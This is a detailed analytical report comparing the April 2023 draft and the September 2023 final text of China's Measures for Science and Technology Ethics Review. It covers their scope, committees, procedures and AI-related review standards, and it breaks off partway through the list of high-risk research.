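# China's 2023 science and technology ethics review rules: what changed between the April draft and the September final text

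## From the April 2023 draft to the published rules

China's Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (科技伦理审查办法) are national rules on which research an ethics committee must examine before the work begins. They apply to universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies, and extend well beyond medicine. Research that uses people or animals needs review, as does research with wider social risks, which includes some work on artificial intelligence (AI). The Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft for comment on 4 April 2023. The ministry and nine other bodies issued the final text, which took effect on 1 December 2023 and still has the word "trial" in its title.

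In an ethics review, a committee reads a study's plan and judges whether the study should go ahead. Members consider what could go wrong and for whom, whether the likely benefit justifies that risk and, if people take part, whether they understand what they are agreeing to. The committee can approve the plan, ask for changes or refuse. It usually belongs to the organisation that wants to do the research. Both the draft and the final text require at least seven members, including some from outside the institution.

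### Why China wanted one rule for all fields

Caixin's *In Depth* (2023) begins its account of the draft with the case of He Jiankui, the researcher who announced the birth of the world's first gene-edited babies in late 2018. In 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. His offences included forging ethics approval documents, according to Jiang (2023), *Trial guidelines unveiled to tighten management of sci-tech ethics review*. In October 2019 the Party and government leadership set up a National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, with its secretariat in the science ministry and subcommittees for AI, life sciences and medicine, according to *《北京市关于加强科技伦理治理的实施办法》起草说明*, the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's drafting note for the capital's ethics policy.

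In 2021, China revised its Law on Progress of Science and Technology, providing a legal basis for the rules. *简评《科技伦理审查办法（试行）（征求意见稿）》*, by three lawyers at the firm Han Kun (顾, 尤 and 郑, 2023), describes the revision as an explicit call to improve the country's science ethics rules. According to a summary by Gu, You and colleagues (2023) of the same firm, Article 112 of the law requires an employer or authority to order a researcher who violates science ethics to make corrections. In serious cases, the authorities can temporarily bar the researcher from publicly funded projects. Both the draft and the final text cite this law in Article 1.

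The CCP Central Committee and State Council gave the political instruction in March 2022, in their *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022). "Opinions" are policy guidance from the top of the Party and the government, which ministries then turn into rules. This document defines science ethics as "the value concepts and behavioral norms that must be followed" in research and development. It describes China's science ethics institutions as imperfect, its rules as incomplete and its progress as uneven across fields. It also outlines much of what the science ministry drafted a year later, including committees inside institutions, a fast procedure for emergencies, a list of high-risk research, and a check by outside experts on the reviews of such research.

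Health research had its own detailed ethics review measures before the April draft. The National Health Commission, the education and science ministries and the national administration for traditional Chinese medicine issued them on 18 February 2023 in *关于印发涉及人的生命科学和医学研究伦理审查办法的通知* (2023). Articles 2 and 3 limit the measures to life science and medical research on people, or on their biological samples and data, at hospitals, universities, research institutes and similar institutions. They therefore don't cover an experiment on mice or a company's work on a recommendation algorithm. Article 53 adds that research on the national list of high-risk activities must also meet the national requirements for such work, but the ministries had not yet published that list in February 2023.

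Other authorities were also writing rules. Zhong Lun Law Firm's *Redefining AI Research Ethical Boundaries* (2023) mentions initiatives in Beijing and Guangdong alongside the health sector's, and presents the national measures as setting uniform standards across sectors. Zhai Xiaomei, a member of the national ethics commission, made a similar case to Jiang, saying that reviewers had struggled with coordination and had no common criteria for evaluation.

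### The draft of 4 April 2023

The science ministry alone issued the draft, and its Department of Science and Technology Supervision and Integrity was responsible for it (Mok, *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews (Trial Implementation) (Draft for Comments)*, 2023). The public had thirty days to comment, from 4 April to 3 May (China Briefing, *Ethical Review of Science and Technology in China*, 2023).

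A reader who opened it found five chapters and an appendix. More than half of the articles, 31 of 57, deal with procedure. The full English version in AGORA's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), a translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, sets out four kinds of review:

- In an ordinary review, the ethics committee meets, discusses the application and votes on it.
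- In a simplified review, two or more members whom the chair picks deal with minimal-risk studies, small changes to approved plans, or routine follow-up reviews, which are repeated checks on research that the committee has already approved.
- In an emergency review, for events such as a public health crisis, the committee generally decides within 72 hours.
- In an expert re-review (复核, which CSET translates as "reconsideration"), a panel that a provincial or national authority convenes checks the ethics committee's first approval of any research on the list, the appendix of seven sensitive kinds of work.

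Little of this was new to hospitals, because the February health measures already included a simplified procedure, a 72-hour limit for emergencies and a minimum of seven committee members. 顾 and colleagues describe the list and the expert re-review as the special system that the draft created. This is right in operational terms, although the 2022 Opinions had already required both.

The final text keeps the five chapters and the four kinds of review. It has one article fewer because the drafters merged draft Articles 2 and 4, on the principles of research and of review, into Article 3. They also moved the emergency procedure after the expert procedure and put applications in a separate section. Provisions that did not move are usually numbered one lower than in the draft.

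| Part | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| General provisions | Arts. 1–4 | Arts. 1–3 |
| Who reviews | Arts. 5–9 | Arts. 4–8 |
| Applications and ordinary review | Arts. 10–22 | Arts. 9–21 |
| Simplified review | Arts. 23–25 | Arts. 22–24 |
| Emergency review | Arts. 26–30 | Arts. 35–39 |
| Expert re-review | Arts. 31–40 | Arts. 25–34 |
| Supervision and penalties | Arts. 41–52 | Arts. 40–51 |
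| Supplementary provisions | Arts. 53–57 | Arts. 52–56 |

### Approval and publication

The science ministry was being reorganised when it released the draft. In March 2023 China had adopted a plan to restructure Party and state bodies. The plan created the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Communist Party organ separate from the 2019 national ethics commission. Naughton et al. (2023) describe the new commission's task as overseeing all aspects of science and technology policy. According to gov.cn, State Councillor Xiao Jie told lawmakers that the restructured science ministry would act as the new commission's working arm.

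Observers disagree about how this affected the ministry. The introduction to CSET's *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023) calls the ministry "weakened", and The Diplomat's *The Party Rules* (2023) says it lost strategy and policy-setting to the Commission but kept administrative duties. Naughton et al. instead present the reorganisation as an attempt to strengthen the ministry's oversight of innovation as a whole. The ministry that drafted the ethics rules now answered to a Party commission whose first meeting state media did not report until 21 August.

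The Party commission approved the final text. The notice issuing the rules, China's Ministry of Science and Technology's *关于印发《科技伦理审查办法（试行）》的通知* (2023), records this approval in its opening sentence but gives no date for it. By contrast, the health measures had been passed seven months earlier by the national ethics commission, with the agreement of the State Council, China's cabinet. By September the national ethics commission had become an expert advisory committee under the Party commission's leadership, a change that the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission traces to the same March plan.

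Ten bodies signed the notice. Five are government departments: the science ministry, the Ministry of Education, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs and the National Health Commission. Three are the national academies for the sciences, the social sciences and engineering. The other two are the China Association for Science and Technology and the Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces.

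The wider group of signatories matters in practice because the rules leave much of the enforcement to the supervising authorities, meaning the provincial department or national ministry responsible for a given field, and several of those ministries had now signed. The notice does not explain the military's presence. Article 3 of the final text adds a sentence on national security and state secrets, and Article 8 adds state secrets to what committee members must not disclose. A link between these additions and the military's presence is plausible, but no published document makes that connection. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online content and data security, is not among the ten signatories, even though the rules cover algorithms that can mobilise public opinion.

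The notice is dated 7 September 2023, but the ministry published it on 8 October. This is why some sources call the same text the September measures and others call it the October measures.

### A later start

Article 57 of the draft would have brought the rules into force on the day of promulgation. Article 56 of the final text sets a fixed date of 1 December 2023, 54 days after publication. The fixed date avoided a possible dispute over whether "promulgation" meant the signature in September or the release in October.

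In those weeks, institutions that needed an ethics committee but lacked one had to find suitable members inside and outside their staff and write a charter and working procedures. They then had to register the committee on a national online platform within 30 days of setting it up. According to Zhong Lun Law Firm, that platform was still under development in mid-October. Gu and colleagues advised companies in sensitive fields to use the time to arrange staff and internal policies.

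The health measures took effect immediately, but Article 54 gave existing committees six months to register and institutions nine months to upload studies that already had approval. The final text of the general measures has no such transitional clause, so institutions with studies under way when it took effect on 1 December 2023 had advance notice but no grace period.

### The ministry's reasons, and the missing account of the comments

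On release day, Xinhua's *China unveils trial guideline on review of sci-tech ethics* (2023) reported that the official purpose of the rules was to address unclear responsibilities, irregular procedures and weak mechanisms for ethics review. Global Times' *China rolls out pilot ethical reviews measures on scientific and technological activities* (2023) added the lack of universal review standards to these problems. In *Setting Ethical Guardrails for R&D*, Li (2023) paraphrases a science ministry official as calling the measures comprehensive and generic, with unified requirements for review procedures, standards and conditions in every sector.

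These reasons closely follow the diagnosis in the 2022 Opinions. They explain why China wanted a general rule, but not why the ministry changed particular passages between April and September, since they apply equally to the April draft.

The ministry also answered reporters' questions on 9 October. According to *企业或需自设伦理委员会* (顾, 尤 and colleagues, 2023), the answers covered the background to the measures, the thinking behind them, their main provisions and plans for implementing them. Supervising authorities would write their own detailed rules and set up a system for expert re-review. The paper's summary of the answers does not mention the comments.

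There is no known official account of how many comments the ministry received, who sent them, or which ones it accepted, though one may exist. Chinese authorities sometimes publish this kind of information. For example, when the Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission explained the city's later ethics policy, it reported adopting 30 suggestions from individual experts and ethics managers and 39 from 22 institutions, including Peking University.

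Without such a record for the national measures, the two texts show what changed, but the reason for a change can only be inferred unless another document provides it, as occasionally happens. The final text adds regional ethics review centres (Article 4) and a certification scheme for ethics committees (Article 41). Both appear in the 2022 Opinions, so the drafters could have added them without any prompting from the public.

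Commentators have used the final text to infer how the consultation went. 顾 and colleagues observe that the range of covered research did not change in substance, and infer that no major disagreement arose in industry or elsewhere. The firm's English version omits this remark. The inference is weak, since the ministry could have received strong objections and published the same provisions anyway. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, takes the detail of the final text as a sign of substantial deliberation in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #4*. That is reasonable, but the April draft was already about as detailed, so most of the deliberation probably took place before the draft was released.

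## What the rules cover and who is responsible

Both versions require ethics review for four categories of research. These appear in Article 3 of the draft, which AGORA reproduces in English, and in Article 2 of the final text, the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), which CSET also translated.

| Category | Draft, Art. 3 | Final text, Art. 2 |
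|---|---|---|
| People | Studies with human participants; use of human genes, human embryos, human biological samples, personal information, etc. | Studies with human participants; use of human biological samples, personal information or data, etc. |
| Animals | Research on laboratory animals | Same |
| Wider risks | Research without people or animals that could still raise ethical risks for health, the environment, public order or sustainable development | Same |
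| Other rules | Research that needs review under other national laws or rules | Same |

### Genes, embryos and personal data

The first category no longer mentions human genes or human embryos, but for most work this makes little difference. Blood, tissue and extracted DNA are still biological samples, and both versions of the list end in "etc." (等). A researcher who works only with anonymous gene sequences has a slightly better argument for skipping review than under the draft. Embryos are less obviously "samples", but the appendix still names research that alters the genetic material of fertilised eggs and early embryos, and such work needs an ethics committee's approval before outside experts review it. Genetic material also comes under the fourth category. Zhong Lun's *Redefining Ethical Boundaries for AI-powered Research* cites a separate rule that requires ethics review before anyone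 collects, stores, uses or sends abroad China's human genetic resources.

The new wording is also close to that of the February health measures, whose Article 3 counts people as "research participants" if a study uses their biological samples or their information and data (生物样本、信息数据). The draft, as 顾 and colleagues quoted it in April, opened this category with activities "involving people" (涉及人的) and used the term "research participants" only in the examples that followed. The final text moves the term into the opening phrase. The ministry has given no reason for the change, but it seems more likely that it wanted to align two overlapping rules than to free embryo research from review.

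The official Chinese text uses 个人信息数据, a single compound meaning roughly "personal information data", where the draft had 个人信息, "personal information". The English phrase "personal information or data" adds an "or" that is not in the Chinese, and readers could take it to cover any dataset. A developer who trains a model on satellite images of farmland is not using personal data in this sense.

### AI research without human subjects

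That developer may still need a review under the third category, whose Chinese wording is identical in both versions. This category covers a team that trains a model to steer vehicles or rank news stories, even if nobody takes part in an experiment. The threshold is low, because a project qualifies if it "may" bring ethical risks. But the institution itself first judges whether its project qualifies, through a risk assessment (draft Article 10, final Article 9). A careless company could decide that its model threatens neither health nor public order and never apply for a review.

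Zhong Lun also reads the fourth category as including China's rules on recommendation algorithms and on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated media. This reading is less certain, because both rules require providers to maintain an ethics review system but don't specify that a particular project needs review. Another item on the firm's list, on audits of personal data handling, was only a draft.

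The comparison supports the view of 顾 and colleagues that the scope did not change in substance.

### Which organisations need a committee

Draft Article 5 and final Article 4 make every university, research institute, hospital and company responsible for managing ethics review. An organisation must have its own ethics committee if it works in a field such as life sciences, medicine or AI and its research involves "sensitive" areas of science ethics (科技伦理敏感领域). Other organisations with research to review may set up their own committee or commission a qualified one elsewhere.

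Neither version defines "sensitive", though both have an article of definitions (draft Article 53, final Article 52). Whether an AI company must set up a committee or may choose to depends on the meaning of this word. A committee would be a burden for a small firm, which would have to find seven members, some of them outsiders, provide staff, office space and a budget, and file a report on the committee's work by 31 March each year.

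Commentators differ on which organisations must set up ethics review committees. Zhong Lun writes that enterprises in fields like life sciences, medicine and AI must do so, but omits the condition that their research involve sensitive areas. CSET's introduction to its translation goes further, extending the duty to every organisation that does potentially problematic research. 顾 and colleagues limit it to companies that work in sensitive areas and have a considerable need for review, such as developers of new drugs and medical devices. Article 4 does not contain the second condition. They regret that the boundary is still unclear and think the ministry may issue guidance.

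The "sensitive" areas may be wider than the seven activities listed in the appendix. Article 5 refers to the list by article number, but Article 4 does not refer to it. A company that works on one of the seven activities would still struggle to deny that its work is sensitive.

Some AI companies may need a committee whatever the word means. According to Zhong Lun, a working ethics committee has become a vital criterion for AI companies registering their algorithms. In April 2023, 顾 and colleagues wrote that a fair number of AI companies had begun to build committees voluntarily. A year later, Zhou, Sun and Zhou wrote in *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考* (2024) that most institutes and companies in AI and other emerging technologies had none, and that some organisations knowingly avoided setting one up. Neither article gives a count, so it is unclear how many AI companies have a committee.

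Article 13 of the final text also covers people who do research without an employer, whom the draft did not mention. They must commission an outside committee in writing. Zhou and colleagues note that such researchers previously had to attach themselves to an institution. CSET's English translation obscures this change by rendering "people without a work unit" (无单位人员) as a work unit that "has no personnel".

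### Who sits on the committee

Most of the membership rules in draft Article 8 carry over into final Article 7. Both versions call for at least seven members, including outside members, specialists in the relevant science, experts in ethics and law, and people of different genders. Members still serve renewable terms of up to five years.

The final text also drops sociology from the draft's list of members' professional backgrounds. A committee can still appoint a sociologist, because the Chinese list is open-ended (伦理、法律等, "ethics, law, etc."). The drafters made the same cut in the article on expert re-review panels, which suggests a deliberate choice. The change may make meetings easier to convene. At least five members must attend, and they must represent the different categories in the membership article, so under the draft a small company could have worried that it needed a sociologist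 at every meeting.

The final text adds "a number of" deputy chairs. Only the chair, or a deputy chair whom the chair designates, can now run a review meeting (Article 14). The draft let the chair delegate this task to any member.

Under the draft, institutions in ethnic minority areas were to consider including members of minority groups on their committees. The final text instead requires members who are familiar with local conditions, so a committee in Tibet or Xinjiang could meet the requirement with no minority members. Zhong Lun's summary uses "preferably" for this requirement, which is weaker than the Chinese 应有 ("should have").

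### Regional centres and certification

Article 4 of the final text says only that China should "explore" new professional and regional review centres, and gives them no powers, budget or timetable. Their most obvious use would be to review research for organisations that cannot support a committee. Zhou and colleagues propose something similar. They argue that small research institutes would struggle to build a committee on the scale of a hospital's, although their work can carry serious risks. They want provincial authorities to survey local institutes and form regional committees that link ordinary review with expert re-review.

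Under Article 41, the state promotes a system for certifying ethics committees and encourages institutions to use it, but certification is voluntary and an uncertified committee loses no powers. Gu and colleagues expect certification to help settle which committees are fit to review, and to spread a growing workload among more of them. They connect it with another addition, in Article 8, which asks for members with an adequate "level" (水平) of review skill as well as ability. Zhou and colleagues point out that hospitals are further along, since several certification schemes for medical ethics committees already exist in China and abroad.

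### Secrecy and national security

The new sentence on national security and state secrets in Article 3 also covers trade secrets and "sensitive matters", and requires institutions only to handle them in accordance with the law. It directly follows the requirement to make review systems and procedures public, so it works as a limit on openness. It does not exempt secret research from review, and Article 8's ban on disclosing state secrets implies that committee members will see some. But Zhou and colleagues say that most small or classified institutes had not set up a committee, so such reviews may not take place.

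### Who supervises, and whose rules prevail

Draft Article 41 put no one above the supervising authorities. Under the draft, the science ministry's general tasks were to build the registration platform and interpret the rules. Final Article 40 makes the ministry responsible for overall guidance of ethics supervision nationwide. The ministry should consult the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission on important matters, but the commission's advice is not binding. The supervising authorities still do the daily work, including setting up the expert re-review.

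The final text changed when a ministry's special rules for its own field prevail over the general measures. Under draft Article 55, the special rules' requirements had to be "not lower" than those of the general measures. Under final Article 54, the special rules must conform to the "spirit" (精神) of the measures. The final text adds that other existing rules apply to anything the measures leave out.

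The February health measures show why the first test, "not lower", was awkward. Zhou and colleagues compare the voting rules. Approval under the health measures requires the votes of more than half of all committee members, while the general measures require two-thirds of those present. If all seven members of a hospital committee attend, approval takes four votes under the health rule and five under the general rule. If nine members of a fifteen-member committee attend, it takes eight votes under the health rule and six under the general rule. The health rule is lower in the first hospital and higher in the second, so the test gives no consistent answer. Both rules plausibly fit the spirit of careful collective review, and under Article 54 the health rule would then prevail in both hospitals.

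顾 and colleagues read the change as giving ministries more freedom to adjust how strict review is in their field, and indirectly giving companies more room. They add that the word "spirit" leaves the relationship between the rules uncertain. The word also gives weight to the science ministry's power of interpretation (Article 55), because nobody can establish a rule's spirit by comparing numbers. The clause also matters for later sector rules, such as the 2026 AI ethics measures translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*.

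Hospitals' immediate worry was duplication. In April, 顾 and colleagues asked whether a hospital would need two committees or could give both jobs to one. Zhou and colleagues take Article 54 to mean that a hospital with a well-run committee generally doesn't need another if the existing one covers both sets of requirements. This reading is sensible, but it is an inference because the article doesn't mention existing committees. Zhou and colleagues also warn of repeated inspections by different authorities, and say it is unclear whether a hospital's joint project with another institution must be registered on both the health and science platforms.

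This history further weakens Han Kun's inference that the consultation met no major disagreement, which the firm drew from the unchanged scope in Article 2. The firm's April commentary had complained that supervision was unclear and that it was uncertain which standards medical research would follow, and the final text changed the articles on both points. Those changes may have come from outside comments or from negotiation among the ten issuing bodies, one of which, the National Health Commission, had its own review rules to protect. In either case, the unchanged Article 2 is poor evidence of agreement about the other articles.

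### Penalties without a price list

Final Article 47 adds one named offence, interfering with or obstructing an ethics review. Draft Article 48 already listed the others: obtaining approval by fraud or forging documents, starting without approval, going beyond what the committee approved, and skipping the expert re-review for research on the list. The draft's catch-all for other violations could also have covered obstruction, so the addition is mainly a clarification. Neither version names failure to set up a required committee as an offence, so it would fall under the catch-all.

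Neither version sets a fine. Both leave punishment to "the agency with jurisdiction" under other laws. 顾 and colleagues see no substantive change in liability and refer companies to the Civil Code, the Criminal Law and Article 112 of the Law on Progress of Science and Technology. Besides the corrections and funding bans already described, Article 112 lets authorities halt research that has public funding or has produced illegal gains, recover the funding and confiscate the gains. In serious cases they can publicise the violation and punish the managers directly responsible. For an AI company that relies on private investment, confiscation and bad publicity are more credible threats than a ban on public funding.

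Institutions investigate their own violations first (Article 49). If the institution or its head is suspected, the authority above it investigates instead. Where no such authority exists, as with some companies, the case goes to the provincial science department.

### Chongqing puts AI in a category of its own

Article 53 lets provincial authorities write their own detailed rules. Chongqing's Science and Technology Bureau did so in *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引* (2024), which repeats the four national categories of research that need review and adds a fifth for the management, development, supply and use of AI. The guidance is dated 23 December 2024 and took effect on 1 February 2025.

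The new category is wide, covering policymaking and technical standards for AI as well as the sale, purchase and operation of AI products. It has no risk threshold, whereas the national third category requires at least a possible ethical risk. Read literally, it would require an ethics committee to review an office's purchase of a chatbot subscription, which the bureau is very unlikely to have intended. Article 1 cites national ethical norms for AI among the guidance's sources, and the bureau may have borrowed a description of the whole AI sector without narrowing it to activities that need review.

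Under Article 27, the document is general guidance and any law or regulation that provides otherwise takes precedence, which softens its effect. The guidance also repeats the national duty to form a committee, again without defining "sensitive". An AI company in Chongqing therefore knows that the city expects a review of its work, but not whether it must form its own committee.

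## How an ordinary or emergency review runs

Suppose a company with a language-learning app wants to test an algorithm that chooses each learner's next exercise. The algorithm will use the ages, study records and mistakes of 20,000 learners, some of them children. The project needs an ethics review because it studies people and uses their personal data. It doesn't need expert re-review because it neither shapes public opinion nor makes decisions in a dangerous setting, and so falls outside the list of activities that require one. The company's ethics committee has seven members, the minimum in both versions.

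A company starting this project now would look first to the AI ethics measures of April 2026. Article 35 of those measures, in Geopolitechs' translation, keeps the 2023 text in force for anything they don't cover, including the vote needed for approval. In May 2026 the industry ministry launched a trial of AI ethics reviews in selected provinces, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

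### From risk assessment to acceptance

The project leader first assesses the project's risks, using a method that the company's ethics committee has written (final Article 9). In the final text, the leader applies for review if the assessment finds that the project falls into a category in Article 2. Draft Article 10 also required an assessment but did not tie it to the application.

This makes risk assessment more important, but few tools exist for it. Zhou and colleagues say that institutions struggle to quantify ethical risk, and the main guidance they can point to is a June 2023 document on weighing the benefits and risks of new drugs. That document would be little help to a company checking whether its algorithm gives some children worse lessons. Zhou and colleagues recommend that each institution set up a risk assessment department, which is realistic for a large hospital but not for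 a small software firm.

Both versions ask for the same six groups of application papers:

- an overview of the project, with any earlier ethics reviews
- the research plan, its risks, the emergency plan and the form in which the company will announce results
- the team's qualifications and ethics training, the funding and any conflicts of interest
- consent forms and an account of where the data come from
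- a signed promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity
- anything else the committee wants.

The committee then decides whether to accept the application. Final Article 10, unlike draft Article 11, requires it to say which review procedure will apply. If papers are missing, the committee must name them all at once. Neither version sets a deadline for acceptance, and the time limit for the review starts only at acceptance, so a committee could hold an application for weeks without missing a deadline.

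### The meeting and the vote

At least five of the seven members must attend, in person or by video (draft Article 13, final Article 14). They can call in the project leader to explain the plan and invite outside experts, who have no vote. In the English version that AGORA reproduces, the draft excluded experts with "conflicts of interest". The final text excludes only those with a direct interest (直接利益关系), so the committee could now more easily invite a professor who once worked with the company's head of research but has no stake in the app.

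Approval requires the votes of two-thirds of the members present (draft Article 15, final Article 16). If only five members of a seven-member committee attend, four can approve a project.

Zhou and colleagues write that the measures "adjusted" (调整) the attendance and voting rules to suit newer and smaller committees outside medicine. They are comparing the final text with the health measures of February 2023, not with the April draft, which already had both rules. They may well be right about why the ministry first chose these rules, though they cite no official statement of its reasons.

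### What the committee must check

The ordinary procedure changed most in its standard for research with data and algorithms. The first and third rows of the table and the new clause on users matter most to an AI company.

| Subject | Draft, Art. 14(5) | Final text, Art. 15(5) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The data processing plan follows national rules on data security | Collection, storage, processing and use of data, and work on new data technology, follow national rules on data security and personal information |
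| Data security risks | Monitoring and emergency plans are appropriate | Same |
| Algorithms | Research and development of algorithms and systems is fair, impartial, transparent, reliable and controllable | Design, implementation and application of algorithms, models and systems follow the same principles and meet relevant national requirements |
| Ethical risks | No separate requirement | Plans for assessing and checking ethical risks, and for emergencies, are reasonable |
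| Users | No separate requirement | Protection of users' rights and interests is comprehensive and appropriate |

Under the draft, the committee could have considered only how engineers built and tested the algorithm. The word "application" (应用) in the final text means the committee must also consider how the company will use the algorithm. If the algorithm tends to hold older learners back by giving them easy exercises, the committee has a clear reason to object before the company offers it to everyone.

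The clause on users has a similar effect. Both versions protect research participants, with requirements on consent, compensation for injury and special care for vulnerable groups, which presumably include the children in this test. A learner who joins the app a year later is a user but not a research participant. The final text does not list users' rights, so the committee would have to decide whether learners should be able to switch the algorithm off, complain about it or have their data deleted.

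The reference to personal information adds less, because draft Article 14(3) already required research with human participants to comply with personal information rules. It could still matter to a team that works only with stored records and does not think of the people in them as participants.

CSET's English version of the final text leaves out two parts of this standard that appear in the official Chinese text, so comparing only the English versions understates how much the standard grew. It omits the requirement that algorithms meet "relevant national requirements" (符合国家有关要求), which obliges the committee to check the project against China's other rules on AI as well as general principles. It also omits the word 审核, which adds a check of the risk assessment.

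For a company that already has a committee, this change affects every algorithm project the committee reviews. 顾 and colleagues did not mention it when they compared the two versions for the firm's clients in October 2023, perhaps because they considered it minor compared with the duty to form a committee.

Neither version specifies how to measure fairness or how much transparency is enough, so two committees could reach opposite decisions on the same app. The 2026 AI measures are more specific and require reviewers to examine how the developers chose the training data, whether users can intervene in the system's operation, and whether logs allow someone to trace what happened. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) also highlights the selection of training data.

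The final text dropped two other requirements. Draft Article 14(2) required a project to be able to produce "new knowledge or valid information" and to have scientific and social value. Final Article 15(2) requires only scientific and social value. The app company gains little from this change, since it would still have to explain how the test benefits people other than its shareholders.

Draft Article 14(6) also required committees to check that papers and other announcements followed publishing ethics and were made in an appropriate way and at an appropriate time. The same item in the final text covers only conflicts of interest. If the company plans to advertise "proven" results halfway through the test, the final text gives the committee no specific standard to cite against the plan. The committee will still know something about the plan, because the application must describe how the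 company will announce its results. It can object under the catch-all provision, which lets it review anything else it considers necessary.

### Decision and appeal

The committee can approve the project, approve it with changes, ask for changes and review it again, or refuse. In both versions, it generally has 30 calendar days to decide after accepting the application. Both also allow an extension in special circumstances, but under Article 17 of the final text the committee must say how long the extension will last.

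A committee can decide quickly without reviewing carefully. Zhou and colleagues report that many institutions face tight deadlines for funding applications and their committees often simply stamp the papers, though they give no figures. The company in this example is not applying for a grant, but a product launch could create the same pressure.

If the committee refuses approval, the project leader can appeal to the same committee in writing, with reasons and evidence. If the grounds are sufficient, the committee must make a new decision. Article 17 of the April draft made this second decision final, but Article 18 of the September text leaves out that sentence.

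The omission helps the applicant less than it might seem to, because the measures create no higher body to hear a further appeal. The most natural reading is that the applicant may return to the same committee with new evidence. An applicant might also ask the supervising authority to step in, but the appeal article does not oblige the authority to respond. The 2026 AI measures add deadlines of three working days to appeal and seven for a new decision if the grounds are sufficient, but the original reviewers still hear the appeal.

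### After approval

The committee must check again, while the project is running, whether the company is following its plan and safeguards and whether the risks to participants have changed. It can suspend or end the project.

Draft Article 18 called for a follow-up review generally "not less than once a year". Under final Article 19, the interval should generally not exceed 12 months. This closes a small gap, because under the draft a committee could have checked the app in January of one year and December of the next, almost 23 months later, and argued that it had met the rule.

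Suppose that, three months into the test, the company wants to add recordings of learners' voices. In both versions, the project leader must report any change of plan that could alter the ethical risks, and the committee can require a new review. Draft Article 19 required the project to pass that review before going ahead. Final Article 20 drops this explicit requirement. Instead, the committee assesses the risks and benefits and gives an opinion on whether the work should continue or pause.

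The company still could not safely start recording. Both versions make it an offence to go beyond what the committee approved (draft Article 48, final Article 47), and the committee can suspend the project under its follow-up powers. Removing the bar matters more if the plan stays the same but the committee orders a new review because the risks have changed, since work can then continue unless the committee stops it.

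Final Article 20 makes that situation more likely because it adds "changes in the external environment" (外部环境变化) to the events that the project leader must report. These changes could include a new law on children's data, or research showing that similar algorithms discourage weaker learners. The draft mentioned only changes to the project's own plan. Under the final text, a company must therefore watch for more kinds of problems, and the committee decides whether work must pause.

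In April, 顾 and colleagues described the draft's rules on voting, appeals and renewed review as more detailed and stricter than those in the health measures. The final text keeps the voting rule but softens the rules on appeals and renewed review.

### Partners and outside committees

If a university joins the project to analyse the results, the company must consider whether both institutions' committees will review it. Under draft Article 20, the lead institution "shall" set up a way to coordinate the reviews, and its partners must send it their decisions promptly. Final Article 21 drops the partners' duty and provides that the lead institution "may" (可) set up such a system, including recognition of each other's results, if circumstances call for it.

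This gives small partnerships more freedom, but each partner can more easily assume that the other has looked at the difficult questions. Zhou and colleagues describe China's arrangements for recognising reviews across fields and regions as incomplete, so many institutions may have had no system to join. Under both texts, international projects must pass whatever ethics review each partner's country requires (draft Article 21, final Article 12).

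A company that has no committee, or whose committee cannot handle the review, must commission a suitable outside committee in writing. 顾 and colleagues present outside review as a flexible option for firms that need not form a committee. These firms have flexibility in who reviews a project, but any project within the scope of the measures still needs a review.

The draft put this rule at the end of the ordinary procedure (Article 22). The final text moves it to the section on applications (Article 13), making clearer that the rule also applies to simplified and emergency reviews.

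The same duty applies to people with no employer, such as an independent developer who tests an algorithm on volunteers. CSET's translation of final Article 13 obscures this group. The 2026 AI measures have a similar rule for applicants with no affiliated institution.

Zhou and colleagues say reviewers still have to work out how to control the quality of an independent researcher's work and carry out follow-up reviews. A company's own committee can ask in person to see the data, but an outside committee may have only the written agreement to rely on.

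### When two members are enough

The simplified procedure changed little (draft Articles 23–25, final Articles 22–24). Two or more committee members can review a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life or a health check-up. The app test might qualify if it used only anonymous scores from adults, but it uses children's personal records, so a full meeting is safer. A later request to correct a typing error in the consent form would suit the simplified procedure better.

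Reviewers using the simplified procedure can approve a project but cannot reject it. A negative opinion, a doubt, a disagreement or a member's request sends the case to a full meeting. The final text requires the written decision to explain why the committee used the simplified procedure. CSET's English version of the draft requires "the reasons and basis" of the decision but doesn't specify what these must cover, so the change may be a clarification or only a difference in translation.

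### The 72-hour target

Suppose that during an epidemic, a developer wants to build a system that assigns intensive-care beds without waiting for a doctor. It would probably be on the list, because it makes highly autonomous decisions that affect people's health. It would then need expert re-review as well as the ethics committee's approval.

In both versions, the committee can set up a fast track to meet the 72-hour target. A member who knows the field must take part, or the committee must invite an outside adviser who does. Nobody may use an emergency to avoid review or lower its standards (draft Article 30, final Article 39).

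Draft Article 27 did not say whether the 72-hour limit for emergency reviews included expert re-review. Elsewhere the draft gave the authority about 30 days to return the experts' opinion, so the developer could have waited three days for its committee and another month for the experts. Final Article 36 includes the expert re-review in the 72 hours.

The new rule can leave the authority little time. If the committee takes 60 hours, the authority has 12 left to assemble at least five experts, give them the papers and collect their votes. The 2023 text does not divide the time between the committee and the authority. For AI projects, Article 27 of the 2026 measures now does, and the committee is expected to finish its part within 36 hours. Both sets of rules include the word "generally" (一般), which leaves room for delay.

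Most of the final text's emphasis on crises was already in the April draft, which had five articles on emergency review. Zhou and colleagues, who count 14 uses of the word "emergency" (应急) in the final text, see the emphasis as strong and new. The main addition since April is the rule on counting time spent on expert re-review. Its effect depends partly on when the three-day period starts, which neither version specifies. If it starts when the committee accepts the application, as in an ordinary review, time spent obtaining missing documents is added to the three days.

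## The list of research that needs a second, expert review

The list has seven entries, and the system for assigning intensive-care beds would probably fall under the last. In plain words, the entries in the final text are:

1. making new species that could greatly affect human health, people's values or the environment
2. putting human stem cells into animal embryos or fetuses and growing them into whole animals in an animal's womb
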